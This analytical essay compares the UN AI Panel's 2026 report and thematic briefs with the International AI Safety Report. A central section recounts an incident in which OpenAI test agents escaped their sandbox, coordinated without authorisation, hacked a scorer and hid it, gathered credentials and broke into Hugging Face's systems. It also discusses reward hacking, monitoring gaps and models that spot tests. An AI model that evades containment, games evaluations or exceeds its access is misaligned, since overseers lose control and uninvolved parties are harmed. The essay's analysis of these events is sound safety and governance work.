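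AI has brought clear benefits where institutions were ready for it. In India it has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it prevented blindness because an existing care network treated the patients it identified. The Panel also describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. During mathematics practice, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than those without AI, and students with a tutor that gave only hints did 127% better. In a later test, the group that had used the ordinary chatbot underperformed, while the hints reduced the harm. The experiment is some of the best evidence in the report because random assignment makes it likely that the software caused the difference.

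The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 15% relative decline among young American workers in exposed jobs, while Humlum and Vestergaard found near-zero effects in Denmark. The Panel concludes that institutions explain the contrast. Researchers could test this by looking at Danish workers aged 22 to 25 in the same occupations, but the Panel does not mention such a comparison. It warns about "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate what their AI can do, and advises caution when employers blame layoffs on AI.

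### Persuasion and children's safety

Developers can make a chatbot much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training after the main stage raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and that the choice of instructions raised it by up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a 51% increase would turn a ten-point shift in opinion into a shift of about 15 points.

The Panel also cites a finding that raters judged 15% to 40% of the claims from persuasive models to be probable misinformation, yet the false claims were as persuasive as the true ones. One model moved opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. These results come from experiments in which people agreed to talk to a chatbot. In a real campaign, voters can end the conversation and also hear from the other side.

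The Panel is inconsistent about AI's effect on elections. Early in the report, it says that deepfakes have "heavily influenced" elections in documented cases. In a later box, which is more reliable, it explains that experts disagree about whether AI interfered in several well-known examples. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in 2024, but the role of social media in that case is still disputed.

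The findings on children are among the most alarming. UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. Panel member Sonia Livingstone said at the Global Dialogue in July that "up to one child per classroom" had reported this (Johnson, 2026, *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?*). Her figure is the top of a range, not the average.

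The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. The charity can count only the material it finds, so the true number is certainly higher.

The Panel also reports that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. It links deaths to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. Its main evidence for this link is lawsuits and a mother's testimony to the US Congress about her 14-year-old son. The testimony deserves serious attention, but the lawsuits' claims are allegations until a court has ruled on them. The Panel makes this clearer in the text than in its heading, "Fatalities linked to sycophancy".

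### What the Panel cannot yet conclude

The report ends with examples of subjects on which the Panel cannot draw confident conclusions:

- whether gains in productivity on single tasks add up to gains for a whole economy
- how AI will change employment overall
- how far AI raises the risk that people outside governments will misuse chemical and biological technology
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle, because nobody measures this in a standard way
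- what the AI supply chain does to the places it passes through, from mines to waste dumps
- whether the instruments for governing AI work
- how the effects of AI on individuals add up to effects on society

AI's effect on productivity is still uncertain, perhaps because firms must first reorganise their work and train their staff, which costs money before it brings any return. Factories had electricity for decades before they became clearly more productive, because owners had to redesign them around electric motors. Weak results so far could therefore be followed by either large or small gains.

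More knowledge about AI would not settle the question by itself. In a 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected American productivity to grow by 1.2% a year by 2030, or by 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advanced rapidly. (The Panel's main text treats the 1.2% as AI's contribution alone, but its footnote gives it as total growth.) Most of the disagreement was among experts who assumed the same pace of AI progress but differed over how the economy would absorb it.

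On governance, the Panel counted more than 40 types of instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, and found that few of them come with any measure of their real effect. Dickinson (2026), in *AI explained*, an article for the UN's news service, described these as "more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines". That makes the number of documents sound much smaller than it is, since one type can include hundreds. The lack of measurement also weakens the Panel's central warning, because it is hard to be sure how far safeguards have fallen behind without knowing how well they work.

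The list omits loss of control, although the evidence for it is at least as limited as the evidence on jobs. The Panel calls its list a set of examples, so the omission may mean little. But a government using the list to decide which research to fund would not learn that scientists do not yet know how often agents resist control outside the laboratory.

### Disagreement, single studies and recommendations

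The Panel does best on questions where researchers openly disagree. On economic growth, for example, it explains which assumptions lead to different forecasts. It also presents open models fairly, with a table comparing how much control each type of model leaves to users and to the developer.

The Panel's report is less careful with single studies. It relies on one article for the general claim that AI tools "have improved" the monitoring of conflicts between people and wildlife by 65%. The estimate that over 1,000 languages are ready for AI comes from one 2026 paper, which Panel member Anna Korhonen co-wrote and the report cites repeatedly. Experts in a small field can hardly avoid citing their own work, and the estimate may be sound, but it rests on one team's method.

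Some passages also come close to making recommendations, despite the ban on them. The Panel writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. It calls moving from content moderation to regulating system design "the most urgent governance shift required". A government that prefers to moderate content would reasonably read this as advice.

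Other passages show how the Panel could make the same points within its mandate. For example, it says that better access to computing power would reduce the dependence of countries that lag behind, which describes the effect of a policy and leaves governments to decide whether they want it. The Panel is less convincing when it calls a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option", because it is itself a UN body. António Guterres, who was not bound by the Panel's mandate, told governments at the launch "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). That was a political appeal, and the Panel's evidence cannot show on its own that acting early is better than acting later with more knowledge.

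### Who is missing from the definition of AI

The Panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" and turn inputs into outputs "with varying degrees of autonomy and adaptiveness". Salvaggio objects that this definition leaves out the people who build the systems. He compares it with three earlier definitions from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Union.

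| Definition | The system's objectives | Design |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Systems "are designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | "Designed to operate" with some autonomy |
| The Panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Salvaggio calls the result the "system from nowhere", a product that seems to have no maker. He finds the same habit in the Panel's remark that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. This strengthened the chatbots' tendency to flatter, and executives then released the product. If policymakers believe that the flattery arose by itself, they may overlook the companies' part in it. He adds that the Panel hardly mentions the workers who label data and moderate content.

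The comparison of definitions is accurate, but Salvaggio goes too far when he says that the people responsible for harm are "effectively absent" from the report. He quotes one counterexample, the Panel's statement that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions", but dismisses it as fleeting. The Panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and lists the choices that produce it, from training to the algorithms that select what people see. It says that private firms make many of the decisions about frontier models, and it names several of the companies.

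He is also too quick to reject the idea that a model can behave in ways its developers did not choose. He argues that models did not learn to lie, because developers gave them instructions that did not rule out lying as a way to reach the goal. But failing to rule out lying is different from intending it, and developers often discover such behaviour only when they test the finished system. They are still responsible for it, as an engineer is responsible for a bridge that cracks in a way nobody foresaw. The Panel can therefore describe unintended behaviour without excusing anyone, if it says who trained and released the system.

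The Panel often fails to do that, so this part of the criticism holds. Writing that companies trained chatbots on ratings that favoured agreement would be more accurate than writing that chatbots developed sycophancy. It would also be more useful to legislators, who can require companies to change how they train and test their products.

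## The thematic briefs: reports between the annual reports

The Panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, drew its evidence on loss of control almost entirely from laboratories. AI agents at OpenAI had first reached the internet without permission five weeks before the release, but the company did not yet understand what was happening and the Panel could not have known. By mid-July the agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The next annual report was ten months away, so the Panel assessed the incident in a thematic brief, a short paper on one subject, which it released on 21 September. A second brief, on how countries can build the capacity to use AI, followed in November.

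### How the Panel chooses and checks a brief

Thematic briefs cover emerging issues and inform the Global Dialogue, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the first brief. The resolution lets the Panel's members choose the subjects, and they have not published how they choose them. Tucker and colleagues ask why the Panel started with the incident in its first brief rather than another.

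The incident was a reasonable choice for the first brief. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own. The evidence was also unusually good, because both companies published accounts of what went wrong and outside investigators read the agents' transcripts. The second brief's subject, the capacity gap between rich and poor countries, is neither sudden nor new, so the Panel must have had a different reason for choosing it. Both briefs came out just as governments were gathering for a large meeting, so the diplomatic calendar may influence what the Panel writes about as well as when, though two briefs are too few to establish a pattern.

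The Panel had 26 days to produce its first brief after the most detailed evidence was published, compared with 17 weeks for its preliminary report. The Panel stresses that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This protects the brief from political editing, but also means nobody outside the Panel had to check it, and the Panel describes no review by outside experts.

The brief differs from the annual report mainly in that the Panel plans to update it after publication. The Panel labelled it an "advance unedited version" and said it would post updated versions at the same web address, with the earlier ones listed below. If it does, readers will be able to see what changed.

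### What happened at OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. The agents got round the restrictions, communicated across tests that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs the leading online repository of AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps, according to *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the web page on the brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

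Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The damage seems to have been modest for an attack of that size. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models that users download.

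OpenAI took about a week to notice that its own agents were behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found that its agents were responsible.

### The three conditions for losing control

The Panel's argument starts from three conditions that researchers have long thought could together lead to loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said in the press release that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The table gives the evidence for each condition from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the main reason for caution.

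| Condition | Evidence from the incident | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goal | Agents tried to fool the scoring system instead of solving the tasks | The goal grew out of a test and might not appear elsewhere |
| Capability | Agents found security flaws that nobody had known about and combined them | Some had far more time to reason than OpenAI's public products allow |
| Environment | The agents had a route to the internet, and OpenAI's usual monitoring was not running | OpenAI had left out protections that it gives its customers |

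The first condition is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence for it comes from outside investigators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two of its staff wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, so that they could trick it and hide their cheating. Early commentators had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the answers, but according to the investigation, they had worked out how to produce those within hours of finding each other.

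The agents were also wrong about the scorer. According to OpenAI, the version in use did not make the check the agents expected, so days of hacking did not improve their scores. "Misaligned" is a fair description of the hacking, since nobody at OpenAI wanted it and it did not help with the test.

In its press release, the Panel goes further, saying that current training methods can lead agents "to adopt goals of their own". Most of these agents were trying to get a high score, which their training had rewarded. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* distinguishes this kind of goal, which depends on the situation, from the fixed and hidden aim in many classic accounts of AI catastrophe. It adds that the incident shows goals that depend on the situation can be dangerous too. Some agents came closer to the Panel's description, though, when they stopped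 working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

Bengio's contrast between a real system and a laboratory is only half right. The agents broke into systems in everyday use, but they did so during a test inside a company, with reduced safeguards, which is close to a laboratory. His claim that this was not an isolated observation of misaligned goals is better supported. In May METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents at four large companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These incidents show that the behaviour recurs, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many times the agents behaved properly.

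Whether OpenAI lost control depends on the definition. It failed to constrain its agents, which is enough under the Panel's definition. The incident does not meet the International AI Safety Report's narrower definition, because OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day an alert went off and so still had a path to regaining control. The title of the Panel's press release accurately refers only to "risk factors" for loss of control.

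### What the Panel declines to predict

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It does not take this uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable, because stopping some agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. Some experts consider human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely, and the Panel says no reliable estimate of the likelihood exists.

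The most quotable sentence in the press release lacks that restraint: "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) took its headline from that sentence. One of OpenAI's safeguards, the isolation of the tests, did fail. But OpenAI had not applied several others, so the incident is weak evidence about how well those work.

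### The plainer explanation

The Panel's own reading is less dramatic. Its "default interpretation and immediate lesson", according to the press release, is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. OpenAI's account supports this. In late May, a team at the company saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests.

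People who work in security mostly took the plainer view. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in monitoring and missed warning signs. Financial firms discussed the incident on a call on 30 July. ORX's *OpenAI rogue agent attack* reports that the incident reinforced their existing approach to AI risk, and that they still considered strong security fundamentals the best defence.

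Hugging Face put more weight on speed. In a later analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), the company said that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". A human attacker could have used the same flaws but could not have tried so many routes so quickly. Willison thinks the whole software industry needs better security. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Governance Intelligence that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. That may be true, but the view also suits Hugging Face's business, which is sharing models openly.

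OpenAI blames both its models and its safeguards. It identifies four kinds of misalignment:

- reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by a route its trainers did not intend
- persistence with tasks that seemed impossible
- unauthorised communication
- agents taking on each other's goals

The second item on the list probably contributed a lot to the first. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Complex cheating had also become more frequent during training, and OpenAI says the training then reinforced it.

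Two of OpenAI's findings may offer only limited support for the security explanation. The company ran its current monitoring system on records of the incident and found that the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind, so this result may overstate how well the monitoring works. The company also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. Some of that drop may come from instructions that change what the model tries to do, in which case the finding is evidence about goals as much as about security.

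The two explanations are compatible, because a security failure is one way of meeting the Panel's third condition, but they lead to different predictions. If poor security was the main problem, such incidents should become rare at companies that isolate and monitor their tests, even as models improve. If the Panel's more serious concern is right, more capable agents will learn to get past those measures too. The events of July don't show which prediction is right, because most of the measures were not in place. Küsters argues in *OpenAI Model Attacks Hugging Face* that the danger lies in how much freedom a company gives a model rather than in the model itself. Limiting that freedom is good advice for now, although companies sell agents because they can work with little supervision.

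Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed. In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last one we get. OpenAI also uses the term "warning shot".

### Misaligned agents or a misbehaving company

Tucker and colleagues reject the Panel's framing altogether. They argue that the system did not fail, because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules, which made harmful shortcuts the logical choice. They think the Panel presented corporate misconduct as a technical mystery and should have paid more attention to legal liability.

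The incentives explain a lot but not everything, since agents in the same tests acted differently. Some called the hacking unethical and refused to join in. One noted that its instructions covered a test target and not Hugging Face, but went ahead after another agent posted a message giving approval.

The Panel also says more about OpenAI's role than the criticism suggests. The brief attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment", which is much clearer about who is responsible than the definition of AI in the July report. It also says that applying liability to advanced AI raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. A court would have to decide what caused the damage before making anyone pay, and a technical explanation of the agents' behaviour would help it do that. The Panel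 could therefore study misalignment and still hold OpenAI responsible.

Tucker and colleagues make a stronger point about language. The Panel says it uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying a humanlike mind. But it also says in the brief that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all" for the benefit of the group, and in the press release that training can lead agents to "knowingly violate safety instructions". The evidence for "willingly" and "knowingly" is text that the agents wrote, which may not reflect what produced their actions. As Forlini points out, OpenAI has also not published the exact prompt it gave them. Readers therefore cannot check which instructions the agents violated.

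### Speed against checking

The Panel released the unedited version so that world leaders would have it during the General Assembly's High-Level Week in New York. Otherwise they would have had to rely on news stories and OpenAI's account of its own mistake. By the time the next annual report came out, the company would have replaced the models involved.

The Panel could have rushed even more and issued a statement in July, but that statement would probably have repeated the mistaken idea that the agents were looking for the answers. By waiting until September, the members could use METR's investigation, which corrected that idea.

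That investigation had its own limits, which also limited the brief. OpenAI asked for the investigation and restricted it to the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the training runs in May and June when the agents first learned to communicate. The three investigators spent a total of six days at the company. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it. The Panel has no power to demand more, so extra weeks of work would not necessarily have produced better evidence.

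The Panel's web page and press release contain harmless slips which suggest that nobody had time for a final read. The Panel gives the brief two different titles on the web page. In the press release, a quotation from Qinghua Lu, a Panel member who works on AI safety, contains almost the same sentence twice.

The brief presents methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers, although Lu's repeated sentence, which begins "We need to adapt existing safeguards", sounds like a recommendation. The UN's own news service reported the options as a demand in a story carried by Global Issues, *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026).

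Releasing the facts in time for the meeting was worth the risk of small errors, since both companies and METR had already published most of those facts. But the claim that safeguards are unravelling was the Panel's own judgement, and the part governments were most likely to remember. A few outside security specialists could have challenged it within days, or the Panel could have saved it for the edited version.

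### The brief on building capacity

The second brief appeared shortly before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN hosted on 23 November. It addresses countries that are unlikely to build a frontier model and may wonder whether they can benefit from AI without one. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel says a country can use existing AI systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build its own.

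The Panel says the choice should depend on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. Applications for specific tasks in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. The Panel considers the economy-wide gains from frontier models still uncertain.

Whichever route a country takes, it needs data, computing power, skills and working institutions. The Panel singles out data and the rules for managing it, because they are the most reusable of these resources but receive the least investment. A collection of medical conversations in a local language, for instance, could help adapt one model this year and test a different one next year, whereas a computer chip loses value quickly. The Panel says a country can adapt an open language model at modest cost, using rented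 computing power and carefully chosen local data.

The Panel returns to the language gaps it described in July and adds that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. A government could therefore buy a chatbot that passed every safety test in English but gives dangerous answers to much of the country's population.

As a remedy, the Panel proposes that countries test systems themselves, using questions developed with native speakers. These tests show how a model handles the way people actually ask about an illness or a loan, which a translated English test can miss. They also cost far less than building a model and make a country a better-informed customer. However, a small set of questions covers only a few of the possible problems, and a country needs trained people to keep it up to date.

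The Panel is too quick to say that adapting open models enables "sovereign AI". Downloading a model brings some independence, but a country that rents computing power still depends on the owner of the machines, and one that adapts a foreign model still depends on the model's developer for better versions.

### Two briefs for different governments

The first brief comes closer to the frank warning that France had asked for at the Assembly briefing in June. The second gives more attention to the benefits for developing countries, as India had wanted.

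| | September brief | November brief |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One incident at two American companies | Ways for any country to build AI capacity |
| Main evidence | Company disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research | Research on AI in different languages and examples of national programmes |
| Occasion | The General Assembly's High-Level Week | The Bridgetown summit |
| Governments best placed to act | Those with frontier developers, above all the United States | Those that mostly import AI |

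The second brief is easier to act on, because a government can fund a training programme or a set of test questions itself, without OpenAI's cooperation. The United States has the most power over the companies in the first brief, but it voted against appointing the Panel. Other governments could still use the first brief to argue for sharing incident reports, because the Panel notes that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to identify every pattern.

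The briefs address separate audiences, but they are in some tension with each other. In the November brief, the Panel says that countries can avoid many AI risks by choosing narrower or adapted systems. Choosing such systems does avoid some risks, such as relying on a frontier model that behaves unpredictably, but it does not protect a country from frontier models that others run. The agents in OpenAI's test attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. Hugging Face is also where many developers get the open models that the Panel suggests adapting. The company found no sign that the agents had tampered with those models, but a country that depends on them has a direct interest in how well American companies contain their tests.

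## The International AI Safety Report, an assessment outside the UN

The International AI Safety Report published short papers between its main reports before the Panel did. Its two "Key Updates" came out in the autumn of 2025, when the Panel had no members yet. Bengio chairs both assessments, but he has the final say only on the text of the Safety Report, which Britain commissioned. The UN General Assembly created the Panel, and its 40 members share responsibility for what it publishes.

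### A British commission

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI through an independent international report. Britain, the host, asked Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). He was already a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

Britain also supplied the secretariat, through what is now its AI Security Institute, and promised to keep doing so until governments agreed on a long-term international home. They do not seem to have agreed on one, and the British Crown still owns the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues list nine secretariat staff from the Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. A British minister could disrupt the project by reassigning those nine people, whereas ending the UN Panel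 would probably require a General Assembly decision.

Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the IPCC was an inspiration for the report. Both the IPCC and the Safety Report review existing research with the help of experts whom governments nominate. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence, but they do not approve any of the Safety Report's content.

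### Who writes it and who has the last word

For the 2026 edition, Bengio led 33 writers, including two lead writers and three chapter leads. They work at universities, think tanks and research groups, mostly in Europe and North America, and none lists an AI developer as an employer. The Panel, by contrast, has four members who work for large American technology companies.

Companies take part at the review stage. Outside specialists read early drafts, and then a combined draft goes to an advisory panel of national nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept. In 2026 the reviewers included 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and about 30 civil society organisations. None of the large Chinese developers took part, although the 2026 edition discusses models from Alibaba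 and DeepSeek. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing were among the senior advisers, but they cannot check claims about a model the way its developer could.

The advisory panel has one nominee from each participating country and international organisation, including academics, officials and executives. The July 2025 list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* includes France's national coordinator for AI and, for Japan, Sony's chief technology officer. The UN's nominee on that list, Amandeep Singh Gill, now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Australia later chose Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

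The British government has said that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of the 2025 edition. "Control" would have been more accurate than "influence", because companies and the governments' nominees commented on the draft, and the writers changed it where they thought the comments justified doing so.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first report, including Bengio's powers as Chair. He chooses the writers and makes the final decision on scope and wording. He must first seek consensus among the national advisers. If they cannot agree, he decides, and an adviser who still objects can have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix.

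Those rules covered only the first report. In the 2026 edition, the writing team "jointly had full discretion" over the content, while the Chair, Bengio, kept "ultimate responsibility" for it. The two statements could conflict if he and the writers disagreed, but he would very likely prevail because he had ultimate responsibility.

Giving one person the final say makes a report quicker to finish and more consistent, and critics know whom to hold responsible. However, the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the Chair's views, so strictly no one endorses every sentence. Giving one person the final say also leaves a report more exposed to that person's blind spots than one on which 40 equals must broadly agree. The right to record a dissent offers some protection, and the Panel has published no comparable provision.

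### The editions and their backers

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), an interim version, came out in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025), followed in January 2025, about a month later than planned.

| Edition | Contributing experts | Who nominated the advisers | Summit that followed |
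|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 75 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | Seoul |
| First full edition, January 2025 | About 100 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Paris |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | Delhi |

The Key Updates appeared on 15 October and 25 November 2025. The team introduced them because the field was changing too quickly for a single annual report, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

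The United States dropped out in 2026. The July 2025 list still had an American nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce, and every other country on it is also on the 2026 edition's list. American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version, for reasons that remain unclear. The edition came out on 3 February, and nine days later the United States voted against appointing the Panel.

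The US withdrawal had a limited effect on the text, because American academics still wrote much of the edition and American companies still reviewed it. A government backs the report by nominating an adviser, which does not commit it to the findings. The loss is mainly political, because the US government has the most power over frontier developers and no longer has a nominee who can explain the findings at home.

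No newer edition or Key Update seems to have followed the February edition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review from November, still cites that edition, whose evidence predates December 2025.

### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues found that capabilities kept improving during 2025, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold rise, close to the result of doubling every seven months, the slower of the two rates the Panel later cited.

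Much of the improvement came from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as letting it use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before answering. Performance was still "jagged", meaning that a system able to answer expert science questions might miscount the objects in a picture.

At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries over half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%.

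Bengio and colleagues present four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to sharp acceleration. This range fairly reflected the evidence in late 2025, but test results published since then do not support the stagnation scenario.

The International AI Safety Report divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from the wide use of AI across a society. Several of its findings already need to be read alongside newer evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda published in July, provides some of that evidence.

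| Subject | Safety Report, February 2026 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | An AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in a competition that used real software | New models raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by over 1,000% |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developers could not rule out that their models would help novices | Models beat PhD-level experts on some tests, with safeguards that users can consistently get round |
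| Open-weight models | Nobody can recall them, and their safeguards are easier to remove | They are 3 to 12 months behind the best models |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities for it | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |

The two cyber figures measure different things, so they cannot be compared directly. But the rise of over 1,000% fits the jump in Firefox security fixes in April.

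Of the February edition's findings, the one on loss of control is now the most outdated. It may still be correct under the edition's narrow definition, but within six months of publication, OpenAI's agents had shown several skills that would help a system escape control, such as finding unknown security flaws and coordinating with one another. A minister who read only that edition today would underestimate the risk.

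The systemic risks that Bengio and colleagues examined included effects on jobs and on people's ability to think and decide for themselves. Early evidence suggested that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and lead people to accept a system's output without checking it. AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed patterns of greater loneliness. The apps may have caused this, but lonely people are also more likely to want a companion.

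### Why the safeguards fall short

In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Most such measures were still voluntary. Getting harmful answers from a model had become harder, but users could still sometimes do so by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Testing before release had also become less reliable, because models more often distinguished tests from real use.

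As a remedy, Bengio and colleagues describe "defence-in-depth", which means layering several safeguards. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) would get past all three. In practice, an attack that gets past one safeguard may also get past the next, so the true share would probably be higher. The extra layers still help. For attacks that get through, the edition also covers measures outside the model, such as protecting critical infrastructure.

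In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was now up to policymakers to act. The Panel's central warning five months later was almost the same.

### How it compares with the Panel's report

| | Safety Report, February 2026 | The Panel's report, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI in seven domains |
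| Authors | A chair and 33 writers | 40 members |
| Authors employed by large technology companies | None listed | Four |
| Outside review before publication | Specialists, national nominees, companies and civil society | None described |
| Final decision on the text | The Chair | Broad consensus of the members |
| American government | Declined to back it | Voted against appointing the members |

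The 2026 Safety Report has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition, which also dealt with bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues limited it to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly so that it would complement the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Panel has whole domains for subjects that the Safety Report now mostly leaves out, such as human rights, culture, and the use of AI in farming and schools.

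The Safety Report has a narrower scope than the Panel's report but goes deeper. It has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary by the think tank BISI. Its three chapters fill about 130 pages, 50 of which deal with managing risks, a subject that the Panel combined with governance and reliability in one of its seven chapters. The sections also list gaps in the evidence. Many references to AI companies' own publications carry an asterisk, so readers can see where a claim relies on the developer's own account. The Panel could adopt that practice with almost no effort.

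Some of this depth comes from having more time. Bengio's team began planning the edition in February 2025 and published it a year later, while the Panel had 17 weeks. The Panel's first comprehensive report, which the United Nations promises for 2027, will be a fairer comparison.

The Panel has a stronger claim to represent the world than the Safety Report does. All 193 members of the General Assembly could vote on the Panel's creation and membership, while the Safety Report's backers are three international organisations and countries that Britain invited to a summit. Of the 29 countries backing the report in 2026, 13 belong to the UN's Western group and only three (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) are African. Eight of the Panel's 40 members are African.

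However, the governments that do take part in the Safety Report are more closely involved in its text. Each of the 29 has a nominee who reads the draft and can object to it, a chance no government had with the Panel's report. The dispute over government influence at the UN therefore ended with a panel that involves governments less than the body Britain set up outside the UN.

Each side also claims to have been first. The British government calls the Safety Report the world's first comprehensive synthesis of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, presents the Panel as the first global scientific body on AI. The UN's claim is reasonable if "global" means that every country had a say, but the Panel had earlier work to draw on.

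The clearest example of what the Panel took from the Safety Report is the evidence dilemma, which frames both reports. The Panel's web page presents the dilemma as a challenge identified in its own report, although Bengio and colleagues had already built the Safety Report's February edition around it.

### Do governments need both?

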